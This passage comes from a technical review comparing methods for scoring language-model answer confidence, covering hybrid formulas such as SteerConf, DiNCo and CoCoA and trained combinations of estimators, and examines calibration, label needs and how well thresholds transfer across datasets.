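To see how a sum and a product differ, suppose that four of the five sampled answers are "Jefferson", so consistency is 0.8, and that a second confidence score is also 0.8. BSDetector's weighted sum is then 0.80, and the product is 0.64. If the second score drops to 0.2, the weighted sum falls by less than a quarter, to 0.62, while the product falls by three quarters, to 0.16.

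A product of numbers below 1 is always lower than their average, so the levels alone don't show that one rule is more cautious. The rules have to rank answers differently. Take a second question for which both scores are 0.5, and define each uncertainty as 1 minus the confidence:

| Rule | Jefferson (0.8 and 0.2) | Second question (0.5 and 0.5) | More trusted answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Confidence 0.62 | Confidence 0.50 | Jefferson |
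| Product of confidences | Confidence 0.16 | Confidence 0.25 | Second question |
| Product of uncertainties | Uncertainty 0.16 | Uncertainty 0.25 | Jefferson |

The two products rank the answers in opposite order. Multiplying confidences makes sense when low confidence is rarely a false alarm, and multiplying uncertainties makes sense when answers given high confidence are rarely wrong. The second assumption is risky for consistency because models repeat some of their errors. For high-risk uses, Hobelsberger and colleagues suggest a more conservative rule of taking the larger of the two uncertainties. This requires a common scale, since a negative log probability has no upper limit while the inconsistency score stops at 1.

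### SteerConf and DiNCo

SteerConf poses the same question several times, with prompts that push the model toward more cautious or bolder confidence statements. Each reply contains an answer and a stated confidence. If μ is the average confidence, σ its standard deviation across prompts, and a the share of replies with the most common answer, the final confidence is

C = μ · 1/(1 + σ/μ) · a

Suppose five prompts produce confidences of 0.5, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0, and four of the five answers are "Jefferson". The average is 0.78 and the standard deviation is 0.17, so the second factor is 0.82. The third factor is 0.8, and the product is 0.51. The formula thus lowers the score when either the stated confidence or the answer changes with the prompt.

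SteerConf also uses the final confidence to select one of the steering prompts and returns the answer the model gave under that prompt. This answer may differ from the one the model would normally give.

DiNCo addresses the problem that a model may express high confidence in several answers that can't all be true. For example, the model might give Jefferson 0.9, Adams 0.6 and Monroe 0.3. DiNCo picks the answer with the highest confidence and divides that confidence by the total for all the candidates, unless the total is below 1. Here it gives 0.9/1.8 = 0.5. The final score is the plain average of this normalized confidence and a consistency score, so a consistency of 0.4 would give 0.45.

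DiNCo uses an entailment model to weight each rival answer before adding up their scores. If "Adams" and "John Adams" both appear, each counts about half, so the same rival isn't counted twice. A candidate that doesn't contradict the chosen answer, such as "the main author of the Declaration of Independence", gets almost no weight. VPD has the same goal, but it has the model make the probabilities sum to 1 instead of correcting them afterwards, as DiNCo does.

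### How the hybrids compare with simpler estimators

Wang and Zhang tested BSDetector, SteerConf and DiNCo on their 12 open-ended settings. They simplified DiNCo by asking for five candidates in a single prompt. The table also includes sampled VPD and SelfCheckGPT for comparison.

| Method | AUROC | ECE | Brier score | Accuracy of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SteerConf | 0.826 | 0.162 | 0.153 | 69.0% |
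| Sampled VPD | 0.825 | 0.086 | 0.127 | 70.5% |
| DiNCo | 0.817 | 0.127 | 0.145 | 69.5% |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.783 | 0.151 | 0.160 | 69.6% |
| BSDetector | 0.776 | 0.173 | 0.172 | 69.6% |

The most direct comparison is between BSDetector and SelfCheckGPT, because both score the same answers using the same samples. BSDetector has the higher AUROC in only three of the 12 settings, despite an extra call for self-reflection. Wang and Zhang did not test BSDetector's consistency score by itself, so self-reflection may still have improved a weaker consistency score. But switching from SelfCheckGPT to BSDetector brings no gain on average.

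SteerConf and DiNCo are much better than SelfCheckGPT, but not better than sampled VPD, which also uses both stated confidence and repeated sampling. The results therefore favor using both kinds of information, but they don't show that a special formula is necessary.

The near tie between SteerConf and sampled VPD hides large differences. Each has the higher AUROC in six settings, and the gap reaches 0.09 on TriviaQA with GPT-5-mini, where VPD leads. Averaging over the three datasets for each model shows a pattern:

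| Model | SteerConf | Sampled VPD |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.848 | 0.826 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.846 | 0.829 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.815 | 0.837 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.795 | 0.809 |

Using SteerConf for the two Qwen models and VPD for the other two would raise the overall average to 0.835. Choosing the better method in each of the 12 settings would raise it to 0.844. Both figures are somewhat optimistic because the methods are chosen using the test results, but they show that selecting a method for each setting could still improve on a fixed combination.

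SteerConf's AUROC should also be read alongside its accuracy. On TriviaQA with Qwen3-4B, SteerConf has a higher AUROC than sampled VPD (0.887 against 0.830), but fewer of its answers are correct (45% against 53%). Wang and Zhang report that SteerConf's accuracy averages 71.6%, slightly higher than that of the other complex methods. However, the 12 accuracies they list average 69.0%, so this advantage appears to be an arithmetic error.

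The opposite happens on the multiple-choice questions of TruthfulQA. SteerConf's AUROC is only 0.765, but about 80% of its answers are correct, compared with 76% when the models answer normally. AUROC measures how well a method's scores separate its own right and wrong answers, not whether the method turns wrong answers into right ones. When methods return different answers, a user should reject the same share of answers from each and compare how many correct and incorrect answers remain.

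UF, the hybrid designed for multiple choice, ranks these answers far better. It also multiplies two factors. The first is 1 minus the model's uncertainty about the question, based on repeated samples. The second measures how firmly the model sticks to an option after UF replaces that option's text with "all other options are wrong".

SteerConf's calibration is worst with GPT-5-mini. On CoQA its ECE is 0.440, even though 96.4% of the model's answers are correct. Wang and Zhang suspect that the model reacts too strongly to the prompt that asks for the least confidence. Such a reaction lowers the final confidence in two ways, because a single low value reduces the average and increases the standard deviation. If the five confidences are 0.10, 0.70, 0.90, 0.95 and 0.95, the average is 0.72 but the final confidence is 0.50, even when all five answers agree.

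GPT-5-mini also has a high ECE with SteerConf on TriviaQA (0.322), HotpotQA (0.200) and TruthfulQA (0.254). Across the three open-ended datasets, SteerConf's ECE averages 0.32 with GPT-5-mini and about 0.11 with the other three models. But SteerConf's AUROC on CoQA (0.776) is higher than sampled VPD's (0.727), so it is still useful to anyone who can calibrate it on labelled answers.

### Why two studies disagree about CoCoA

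Hobelsberger and colleagues concluded in October 2025 that CoCoA was the most reliable method overall, but Chauhan and colleagues reported in August 2026 that it was never the best-performing scorer. The two studies differ in their models, the competing methods, the formula and the measure used to judge the methods.

The October study used one small open model, Llama-3.2-3B, on yes/no questions (BoolQ), questions about a passage (SQuAD), general knowledge (TriviaQA) and school mathematics (GSM8K). CoCoA competed with verbalized confidence, plain sequence probability and sample consistency. It used ten samples, while the other multi-sample methods used five. The table compares it with sequence probability, its strongest rival on AUROC:

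| Dataset | AUROC, sequence probability | AUROC, CoCoA | ECE, sequence probability | ECE, CoCoA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 0.673 | 0.687 | 0.203 | 0.160 |
| SQuAD | 0.836 | 0.844 | 0.122 | 0.062 |
| TriviaQA | 0.841 | 0.841 | 0.147 | 0.167 |
| GSM8K | 0.838 | 0.786 | 0.104 | 0.081 |

CoCoA's average AUROC is 0.790, slightly lower than sequence probability's 0.797. Its leads on BoolQ (500 questions) and SQuAD (310 questions) are small enough that they could be due to chance. It trails on GSM8K by a larger margin, possibly because the entailment model has to compare worked solutions, which can reach the same number by different steps.

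The case for CoCoA in this study therefore rests on calibration, with an average ECE of 0.118 against 0.144. Even this advantage is hard to interpret. Hobelsberger and colleagues rescaled both scores to between 0 and 1 by cutting off the most uncertain 2% and stretching the rest over the full range. This rescaling doesn't use which answers are correct, so a different rescaling could change both ECEs. It also depends on the other answers in the test set, so the same answer could get a different confidence in a harder batch of questions.

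The October study also measures accuracy when an application accepts only answers with a CoCoA confidence above 0.8. On TriviaQA, accuracy rises from 61% to 87%, and 53% of the answers remain. On GSM8K, it rises from 68% to 89%, and 39% remain. These are useful gains over accepting every answer, but the researchers did not apply the same test to sequence probability, so the results don't show how much of the gain comes from the combination.

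The August study tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Gemini-2.5-Pro. It evaluated CoCoA in 24 settings, 20 with short answers and four with computer code. For short answers, it compared CoCoA with other methods that included 18 estimators and combinations trained on labelled answers. CoCoA never ranked first when the trained combinations are included. Among untrained estimators, it had the highest AUROC in three settings: DROP (reading comprehension) with Gemini-2.5-Flash, and BigMath (mathematics) and HotpotQA with Gemini-2.5-Pro.

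How often a method comes first is a poor measure of a combination anyway, as it depends on how many rivals the researchers include. A more informative comparison is between CoCoA and its own two components. These are averages over the 20 short-answer settings, calculated from the AUROC values that Chauhan and colleagues published:

| Estimator | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Consistency measured by entailment | 0.752 |
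| CoCoA | 0.745 |
| The better of CoCoA's two components in each setting | 0.738 |
| Embedding similarity alone | 0.709 |
| Length-normalized token probability alone | 0.701 |

CoCoA is clearly better on average than either of its components, and slightly better than an oracle that chooses between them for each setting. This is good evidence that combining two scores with a fixed formula can work better than choosing one score for each setting. When CoCoA does worse than its better component, the difference is at most 0.02 AUROC.

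CoCoA's advantage over the oracle choice comes entirely from the two Gemini models, where it averages 0.759 and the oracle choice averages 0.743. For the GPT models, CoCoA averages 0.731 and the oracle choice 0.733. Whether a fixed formula is worth using can therefore depend on the model family.

Multiplying by a weak score isn't always harmful. On SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, Gemini-2.5-Pro's token probability has an AUROC of only 0.54 and embedding similarity has 0.81, yet their product reaches 0.82. The token probability has an ECE of 0.46 and 54% of the answers are correct, so the probability must be close to 1 for nearly every answer. Multiplying by an almost constant number barely changes the ranking, but a weak score that varied at random could make the ranking much worse.

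A better component can still matter more than the formula. Measuring consistency with an entailment model, without using token probabilities, beats CoCoA on average. Chauhan and colleagues built CoCoA with embedding similarity, which can miss a changed date or name, whereas Hobelsberger and colleagues used entailment. The August version also compresses the similarity by adding 1 and dividing by 2. An average similarity of 0.2 becomes 0.6, so even strong disagreement among the samples lowers the product by less than half.

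This weakness is clearest on code tasks. CoCoA averages an AUROC of 0.773 over the four models, while simply counting how many sampled programs do the same thing as the original averages 0.853. Two programs can look similar but produce different outputs, and multiplying a poor similarity measure by token probability doesn't correct for this.

The August results also cast doubt on CoCoA as a source of calibrated probabilities. With Gemini-2.5-Flash on SimpleQA, it has a good AUROC of 0.80 but an ECE of 0.49, because only 31% of the answers are correct and the product stays high. Chauhan and colleagues used the product directly, without the stretching used in the October study. Neither study tested both versions of CoCoA on the same answers, so we can't separate the effect of the formula from that of the models or treat a good result for one version as evidence for the other.

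### Merging scores to estimate overall accuracy

MOVAL, a method from October 2026, merges confidence scores to estimate a model's overall accuracy, whereas the four formulas above are meant to show which individual answers to trust. An overall estimate helps a company check whether its model still works on new, unlabelled questions.

The simplest estimate of overall accuracy is the average confidence. If a model answers 100 questions with an average confidence of 0.7, the estimate is 70 correct answers. Errors in individual scores can cancel out in this average, so even a method that gives every answer the same score can estimate accuracy perfectly without identifying which answers are wrong.

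Two scores can rank answers equally well but differ in how closely they estimate overall accuracy. On TriviaQA, Hobelsberger and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.841 for both CoCoA and sequence probability. But CoCoA's average confidence was 69% when 61% of the answers were correct, so it overestimated accuracy by 8 percentage points, compared with 4 for sequence probability. A user who wants to monitor overall accuracy would therefore prefer sequence probability here. A combination that estimates overall accuracy well still needs a separate test before anyone uses it to reject individual answers.

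## Experiments with combinations trained on labelled answers

A trained combination learns from labelled answers how much to rely on each score, so unlike a fixed formula, it can adapt to a setting. For instance, it can learn to ignore token probabilities when a model gives nearly every answer a probability close to 1. However, labelling the answers takes work, and weights learned from a small sample may not suit new answers.

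### How the training works

The user collects a few hundred questions with known answers, has the model answer them, and marks each response correct or incorrect. Every estimator then scores every response, and the user trains a classifier to predict the correctness labels from the scores. The user holds some responses out of the training and measures AUROC on those, because a classifier usually performs better on the responses it was trained on.

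*UQLM* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) describes a free Python toolkit that automates these steps for a weighted average. If the user supplies no grading function, the model that wrote the responses also grades them against the reference answers. The training may then give too much weight to the model's own verdict on its responses, because the grades and the verdict share errors.

The experiments use four main types of classifier. A **weighted average** is the simplest. Its weights are between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, and a search program looks for the weights with the highest AUROC on the training rows. **Logistic regression** also adds up weighted scores, but it allows negative weights and converts the sum into a probability:

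P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + Σ wₖsₖ)))

Suppose the answer "Jefferson" has a consistency of 0.4, a P(True) of 0.9 and a token probability of 0.6. If training produces weights of 3, 2 and 1 and a constant b of −3, the sum is −3 + 1.2 + 1.8 + 0.6 = 0.6, and the probability is 0.65.

The other two types build on decision trees, which split the answers by thresholds, such as "consistency above 0.7". A **random forest** averages several hundred trees, each grown on a different random sample of the rows. **Gradient boosting** grows trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. Trees can learn rules that no weighted sum can express, such as trusting a high P(True) only when the samples also agree.

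### The weighted average of 2025

Bouchard and Chauhan (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, tuned a weighted average for two older models, GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro. They used six datasets of 1,000 questions each: two with numerical answers, two with multiple choice and two with free text. The scores came from 15 samples per question, from language models acting as judges, and, for Gemini only, from token probabilities. They divided the questions into five parts, tuned on four, tested on the fifth, and rotated the parts.

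For Gemini, the weighted average ranked first or second by AUROC on four of the six datasets. The paper says that it typically surpasses its individual components, which is true of most of them but not of the best one. The table shows F1 scores, which here combine the share of accepted answers that are correct with the share of correct answers that are accepted.

| Dataset | Best single estimator | Tuned weighted average |
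|---|---|---|
| CSQA | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| NQ-Open | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| GSM8K | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| AI2-ARC | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| PopQA | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| SVAMP | 0.89 | 0.88 |

The weighted average does better than the best single estimator on one dataset, equally well on two and worse on three, and the two columns have almost the same mean. The comparison favors the single estimators, because the table lists whichever one turned out best on each dataset. Still, a user who guessed that estimator correctly each time would have gained nothing, on average, from combining.

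Bouchard and Chauhan also tried logistic regression but dropped it because most of the components it combined did better alone. This is surprising because logistic regression works well in the later results. They don't describe how they fitted it, so the reason is unclear, but a missing or badly chosen penalty on large weights could have caused the poor performance.

### What 100 labels can do

Bakman and colleagues, who also tested thresholds and altered prompts, combined all 19 of their estimators using only 100 labelled answers. They tested the combinations on 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA and GSM8K, with Llama-3-8B and GPT-4o-mini, and averaged the results over five repetitions. Three of the estimators need a model's internal activations, so they don't work with GPT-4o-mini.

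The estimators return numbers on very different scales, so Bakman and colleagues compared raw scores, scores normalized by subtracting each estimator's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, and scores calibrated with isotonic regression. Normalization needs sample answers but no labels, so a plain average of normalized scores is a fixed combination.

The first column of results below covers all the estimators. The second leaves out LARS and SAPLMA, which are themselves trained classifiers. All values are prediction rejection ratios (PRR) averaged over the four settings.

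| Method | All estimators | Without LARS and SAPLMA |
|---|---|---|
| Best single estimator in each setting | 0.740 | 0.663 |
| Plain average of raw scores | 0.603 | 0.585 |
| Plain average of normalized scores | 0.725 | 0.688 |
| Linear model on calibrated scores | 0.765 | 0.683 |
| Single decision tree on calibrated scores | 0.450 | 0.373 |

When all the estimators are combined, the linear model is clearly better than the plain average. Its weights were set with 100 labelled answers, but the combination relies on far more labelled data than that. LARS had already been trained on 18,000 labelled answers and SAPLMA on 13,000, and both training sets included TriviaQA and GSM8K.

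Without them, the plain average of normalized scores does as well as the linear model. This fits the forecast combination puzzle, in which equal weights are hard to beat when the scores are similar in quality and the labels are few. When a much stronger score is added, the plain average dilutes it and falls behind the linear model. On GSM8K with Llama, the best single estimator has a PRR of 0.72, the plain average 0.62, and the linear model 0.75.

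The averages also don't show that combining failed in one setting. On GSM8K with GPT-4o-mini, no combination without LARS beat the best single estimator, which had a PRR of 0.64, and the plain average of normalized scores reached 0.63. On TriviaQA with the same model, the plain average raised PRR from 0.74 to 0.82, the largest gain in that part of the study.

### Thirty-two settings in 2026

Chauhan and colleagues ran the largest test of trained combinations, using GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Gemini-2.5-Pro on nine datasets. Five have short answers: BigMath and OpenR1-Math (mathematics), HotpotQA and SimpleQA (factual questions), and DROP (reading comprehension). Two contain programming problems. For the last two, the model writes a paragraph about a river or an edible mushroom. The main comparison pools the two programming datasets, which leaves eight tasks and gives 32 settings,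 one for each pair of model and task.

For short answers, the combination could use 19 scores based on token probabilities, ten extra samples per question, and the model's judgment of its own answer. For the paragraphs, which contain about 32 claims each, it scored each claim separately. Most of the eight scores it could use for this measure how well the sampled paragraphs support the claim.

The researchers randomly split each dataset into 70% for training and 30% for testing, and repeated this 25 times. They chose settings such as tree depth by five-fold cross-validation within each training part. Gemini-2.5-Flash graded the short answers and the claims, while test programs checked whether code was correct. Two people checked 400 short answers and agreed with the grader on 98.8% and 96.2% of them, with no sign that the grader favored its own answers.

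All three researchers list CVS Health, an American health-care company, as their affiliation. Two of them also wrote the 2025 paper, and the company publishes the *UQLM* toolkit. The disclosure in the 2026 paper lists one current and two former employees, all with stock or other equity, and declares no relevant conflict. The toolkit is free, but its developers have an interest in showing that combinations work. Nobody outside the company has repeated the study at this scale.

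The best trained combination had a higher AUROC than the best single estimator in 30 of the 32 settings. The exceptions are BigMath with Gemini-2.5-Flash (0.850 against 0.857) and SimpleQA with GPT-4o-mini (0.782 against 0.784), both too close to count as clear defeats. PRR also favored the combination in 30 settings. The gains by task are:

| Task | Average AUROC of best single estimator | Average gain | Range across the four models |
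|---|---|---|---|
| BigMath | 0.84 | 0.024 | −0.007 to 0.058 |
| OpenR1-Math | 0.81 | 0.039 | 0.008 to 0.066 |
| DROP | 0.69 | 0.051 | 0.042 to 0.056 |
| HotpotQA | 0.78 | 0.025 | 0.004 to 0.034 |
| SimpleQA | 0.82 | 0.017 | −0.002 to 0.036 |
| Programming | 0.86 | 0.018 | 0.01 to 0.02 |
| Claims about mushrooms | 0.70 | 0.015 | 0.01 to 0.02 |
| Claims about rivers | 0.67 | 0.030 | 0.02 to 0.04 |

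DROP has the largest and most consistent gain. No single estimator does well on it, and the best one differs between models: CoCoA for Gemini-2.5-Flash, a token-probability score for Gemini-2.5-Pro, a consistency score for GPT-4o and P(True) for GPT-4o-mini. Claims about mushrooms also leave much room for improvement, but the gain there is small. Six of the eight scores for claims come from the same graph of claims and paragraphs, so they probably share many errors.

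### Is the comparison fair?

Chauhan and colleagues picked the best single estimator by its AUROC on the test answers, which they point out favors the single estimator. But they also report whichever of the four classifiers did best and describe no separate data for choosing it, so both sides of the comparison benefit from being selected after the results were known.

A fairer test uses the same type of classifier in every setting, so that only the single estimator is chosen with hindsight. The table below uses the detailed results to compare each classifier with the best single estimator in all 32 settings. Its counts and differences are based on AUROC values rounded to two decimals, so one narrow win for the best of the four classifiers counts as a tie.

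| Classifier | Better / equal / worse | Average difference in AUROC | Average ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the four in each setting | 29 / 2 / 1 | +0.026 | n/a |
| Random forest | 24 / 5 / 3 | +0.023 | 0.040 |
| Logistic regression | 25 / 5 / 2 | +0.017 | 0.045 |
| Weighted average | 24 / 6 / 2 | +0.013 | 0.174 |
| Gradient boosting | 19 / 6 / 7 | +0.010 | 0.063 |

The main result holds for logistic regression alone, which wins 25 times and loses twice, although its average gain is about a third smaller than in the headline comparison. Its advantage over an estimator chosen from the training labels would probably be larger than 0.017, because a user would sometimes choose the wrong estimator. Chauhan and colleagues didn't run that comparison, the most important one for someone deciding whether to select one estimator or combine several.

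Logistic regression is recommended as the best compromise because it works for all types of task and needs fewer labels than the tree-based methods. The random forest has a slightly higher average AUROC, mostly because it does better on mathematics and reading comprehension. On OpenR1-Math with Gemini-2.5-Flash, it reaches 0.90, compared with 0.85 for logistic regression. Gradient boosting is the weakest of the four methods and the most prone to overfitting. For claims about rivers with GPT-4o-mini, its AUROC fell from 0.674 to 0.663 as the share of data used for training grew from 20% to 70%.

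Some of the weighted average's poor results seem to come from a failure to find good weights rather than from a limit of the method. On OpenR1-Math with Gemini-2.5-Flash, it has an AUROC of 0.80, while P(True) alone has 0.86. A weighted average can always match its best component by giving that component all the weight. The search program tried 1,000 sets of weights, which may be too few for 19 scores. Anyone who tunes a weighted average should check that it at least matches its best component on the training answers.

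The study also doesn't include a plain average of all the scores. CoCoA, the only fixed formula in the main comparison, uses two of the scores and never ranked first. So the results don't show how much of the gain comes from learning the weights and how much from using more scores. In the smaller study by Bakman and colleagues, the plain average achieved most or all of the gain whenever the scores were of similar quality.

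### How many labels each classifier needs

On short answers, the weighted average often levels off at 100 to 200 labelled answers. Logistic regression usually needs 200 to 300, though on OpenR1-Math it keeps improving up to 400 or 500. The random forest and gradient boosting need 300 to 500. On programming problems, the weighted average again levels off at 100 to 200, and logistic regression and the random forest at 200 to 400.

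According to the paper's abstract, gains appear with as few as 100 labelled instances, but how much a classifier can learn from 100 labels depends on the model and task. Gemini-2.5-Pro answers 94% of the HotpotQA questions correctly, so 100 labelled answers contain only about six errors. GPT-4o-mini answers 8% of SimpleQA correctly, so 100 labelled answers contain only about eight correct ones. A classifier can learn little about the rarer kind of answer from so few examples, and five-fold cross-validation leaves only one or two of them in each fold. The number of labelled errors, or of labelled correct answers when those are rarer, is a better guide to whether there is enough training data than the total number of labels.

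For paragraphs, the simpler classifiers stop improving much after training on only 10% to 20% of the responses. But 10% of the river dataset is 50 paragraphs, with about 1,600 claims to check, and 10% of the mushroom dataset is eight paragraphs, with roughly 270 claims. An automated grader can check these with little effort if a good reference text exists, as Wikipedia did here. A person would need far longer to check them than to check 100 short answers.

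### Calibration

The best combination had the lowest ECE in 29 of 32 settings, and its ECE never exceeded 0.06. Many single estimators had far higher ECEs. On SimpleQA with GPT-4o, for example, mean token entropy had an AUROC of 0.84 but an ECE of 0.50, because it assigned high confidence to GPT-4o's answers, only 27% of which were correct.

Most of this improvement comes from the labels rather than from combining scores. Logistic regression and the random forest learn to predict the probability that an answer is correct, so they adjust to the model's actual accuracy. The weighted average uses the same scores and labels as the other classifiers, but it learns only which weights rank the answers best, and then averages the raw scores. It stays badly calibrated, with an average ECE of 0.174 and an ECE of 0.42 on SimpleQA with Gemini-2.5-Flash.

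A user could also calibrate a single estimator with the labels, for example through logistic regression with one score as its only input. Chauhan and colleagues did not do this, so they compared combinations fitted to the labels with single estimators that were not. The results are good evidence that logistic regression and random forests produce usable probabilities on answers from the same source, but not that a user must combine estimators to get them.

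### Where more scores don't help

Chauhan and colleagues tested which scores matter by training separate combinations on the 20 short-answer settings, some using only black-box scores and others using only token probabilities from a single answer. The averages below come from their published AUROC values.

| Scores available | Best single estimator | Best trained combination | Settings in which the combination won |
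|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities of one answer | 0.722 | 0.729 | 11 of 20 |
| Black-box scores | 0.758 | 0.787 | 19 of 20 |
| All scores | 0.788 | 0.819 | 18 of 20 |

Combining token-probability scores helps little because all six summarize the same list of probabilities. For example, one takes the lowest probability in the answer, and another the average gap between the two most likely tokens. Most of the gains come from a few settings, such as OpenR1-Math with Gemini-2.5-Flash (0.697 to 0.744). Elsewhere, the combination often matches its best component or does slightly worse.

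A combination also can't add information that its scores lack. On SimpleQA, the best token-probability score has an AUROC of 0.842 for GPT-4o but only 0.542 for Gemini-2.5-Pro, barely better than chance. Combining all six token-probability scores gives 0.852 for GPT-4o and 0.539 for Gemini-2.5-Pro. With all 19 scores available, the combination for Gemini-2.5-Pro reaches 0.863 because it can use the agreement among samples. This is the strongest argument for learning the weights separately for each model.

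The black-box combination has an average AUROC 0.032 lower than the full combination, which doesn't support the paper's claim that black-box combinations are nearly as effective as full ones. The black-box combination improves on the best black-box estimator almost every time, but it only matches the best single estimator from the full set. The gap between the two combinations is largest on OpenR1-Math with Gemini-2.5-Flash, where the black-box combination has an AUROC of 0.785 and the full one 0.902. The best single estimator there is P(True), which requires a token probability.

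HotpotQA with Gemini-2.5-Flash is a notable exception. The full combination has an AUROC of 0.822, lower than the black-box combination's 0.857, even though it uses more scores. One possible reason is overfitting. Gemini gets 93% of these questions right, so 700 training answers contain only about 49 errors, which is little data for fitting the full combination's 19 inputs. The black-box combination has fewer than half as many inputs.

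But the two numbers may not come from the same answers. The best single black-box estimator has an AUROC of 0.828, while the best estimator from the full set has 0.818. The second figure shouldn't be lower on identical test data, because the full set contains every black-box score. Some of the 0.035 gap may therefore come from a difference in the data.

Chance may also have contributed to this result. With only about 70 wrong answers in the whole dataset, Hanley and McNeil's formula gives a standard error between 0.02 and 0.03 for each AUROC. The published intervals are narrower because they measure only the variation among 25 splits of the same 1,000 answers. One of the two people who checked the grader also disagreed with it on about 9% of the sampled HotpotQA answers, the highest rate for any dataset. The result is a good reason to test a smaller combination alongside the full one when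 wrong answers are rare, but it doesn't show that token probabilities are harmful in general.

### Using a trained combination on related questions

Users often have labels for one set of questions and want scores for another. Chauhan and colleagues tested this with pairs of datasets from the same domain. They trained on each dataset and tested on the other for three pairs: OpenR1-Math and BigMath, HotpotQA and SimpleQA, and rivers and mushrooms. For programming, they tested only one direction because one of the two datasets was small. With four models, this makes 28 tests.

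The transferred combination beat the best single estimator on the new dataset in 23 tests, tied in two and lost in three. Compared with a combination trained on the new dataset itself, it lost no AUROC in 13 tests and at most 0.03 in the others. The three defeats were:

| New dataset and model | Transferred combination | Best single estimator |
|---|---|---|
| BigMath, Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.85 | 0.86 |
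| SimpleQA, GPT-4o-mini | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Programming, Gemini-2.5-Pro | 0.79 | 0.81 |

These results are encouraging, especially since the single estimator was again the best one on the new test answers. But the researchers also chose the best of the four classifiers separately for each test. A user without labels for the new questions would have to choose one type beforehand. The paper doesn't give transfer results for logistic regression alone.

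The transfer results also concern only the ranking of answers. Gemini-2.5-Flash answers 93% of HotpotQA questions correctly but only 31% of SimpleQA questions. Because most of the HotpotQA answers are correct, a logistic regression trained on them would probably give probabilities that are too high on SimpleQA, even if it ranked the answers well. A user who relies on the probabilities themselves needs labels for at least some of the new questions.

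Chauhan and colleagues did not test transfer between models or between domains, such as from mathematics to factual questions, and they warn that the losses there could be much larger. Their SimpleQA results support this warning, because a combination trained on GPT-4o would give weight to token probabilities, which have almost no value for Gemini-2.5-Pro. The study covers only closed models, so it doesn't include classifiers on a model's internal activations, which might provide different information with less computation.

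### If there are enough labels to select, are there enough to combine?

Chauhan and colleagues argue that choosing the best estimator takes no less labelling than combining several, because the table of scores and labels needed to choose one can also train a combination. They therefore consider the extra work of combining negligible.

The argument is convincing as far as labels are concerned. Reliably detecting an AUROC gap of 0.02 between two estimators can take more than 2,000 labelled answers, even when half of the answers are wrong. The performance of logistic regression usually levels off at 200 to 300 labels. It doesn't require identifying the better of two similar estimators, because giving each some weight works about as well. A user with 300 labels may therefore find it easier to train a useful combination than to identify the best estimator. The argument is weaker when errors are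 very rare, because learning 19 weights is then harder than choosing among a few clearly different estimators.

After selection, only one estimator runs on each new question, while the full combination for short answers requires 13 calls to the model (one for the answer, ten for samples and two for self-evaluations) and comparisons among the samples. On BigMath with Gemini-2.5-Flash, P(True) needs two calls and has an AUROC of 0.857, while the best combination needs all 13 and has 0.850. On OpenR1-Math with the same model, the extra calls raise the AUROC from 0.861 to 0.902. A user can check on the labelled answers whether the extra calls raise the AUROC before making them for every new question.

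## Tests under changed questions, prompts and tasks

Selecting an estimator and training a combination both rely on past labelled answers. If the questions, prompt or model then change, a different estimator may become the best one, or all the scores may rank answers less well. Even if the ranking stays the same, the scores may shift, so that an old threshold rejects the wrong share of answers. Chauhan and colleagues' trained combinations mostly kept their ranking on related datasets, but those tests didn't cover thresholds.

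### Thresholds set on other questions

Bakman and colleagues tested thresholds for their 19 estimators with Llama-3-8B and GPT-4o-mini. They set each threshold on 500 labelled answers, targeting recall (the share of wrong answers that the threshold flags), and then applied it to 1,000 other answers.

Suppose a user wants to catch half of the wrong answers, and a P(True) threshold of 0.3 does this on maths questions. If 80% of the wrong answers to general-knowledge questions score below 0.3, the same threshold has a recall of 0.80 there, which misses the target by 0.30. Average recall error (ARE) is the mean of these gaps over all targets from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.001:

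ARE = (1/|R|) · Σ |r* − r|

R is the set of targets, r* is a target in R, and r is the recall on the test answers. A perfect ARE is 0, and a threshold that always flagged every answer, or none, would have an ARE of 0.5.

The table shows the ARE on TriviaQA when the threshold comes from TriviaQA itself, Natural Questions (also general knowledge) or GSM8K (maths). MARS is a token-probability score that gives more weight to the tokens that matter most for the answer.

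| Estimator | Llama: TriviaQA | Llama: Natural Questions | Llama: GSM8K | GPT-4o-mini: TriviaQA | GPT-4o-mini: Natural Questions | GPT-4o-mini: GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MARS | 0.035 | 0.025 | 0.077 | 0.050 | 0.046 | 0.040 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.035 | 0.065 | 0.073 | 0.060 | 0.029 | 0.045 |
| Length-normalized probability | 0.030 | 0.093 | 0.103 | 0.055 | 0.035 | 0.049 |
| Degree matrix | 0.041 | 0.033 | 0.169 | 0.051 | 0.051 | 0.142 |
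| P(True) | 0.035 | 0.087 | 0.255 | 0.123 | 0.163 | 0.200 |
| Verbalized confidence | 0.172 | 0.182 | 0.280 | 0.084 | 0.131 | 0.142 |
| LARS (trained) | 0.035 | 0.117 | 0.130 | 0.048 | 0.125 | 0.289 |

If a third of the answers are wrong, sampling error alone produces an ARE of about 0.03, so most of the values in the first column are about as low as they can be. On Llama, P(True) and MARS both start at 0.035, but with a threshold set on maths questions, P(True) rises to 0.255 and MARS only to 0.077. Testing both methods on TriviaQA alone would not reveal this.

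Verbalized confidence misses its targets even when the questions come from the same source, probably because models output only a few different numbers. If a model assigns 0.9 to most of its wrong answers, a threshold flags either all of those answers or none of them.

LARS was trained on both maths and general-knowledge questions, but its thresholds still transfer badly between the two. With GPT-4o-mini, a threshold set on TriviaQA has an ARE of 0.395 on GSM8K, the highest in the study. Training on a broad set of questions therefore doesn't guarantee that one threshold suits all of them. This is also a concern for trained combinations.

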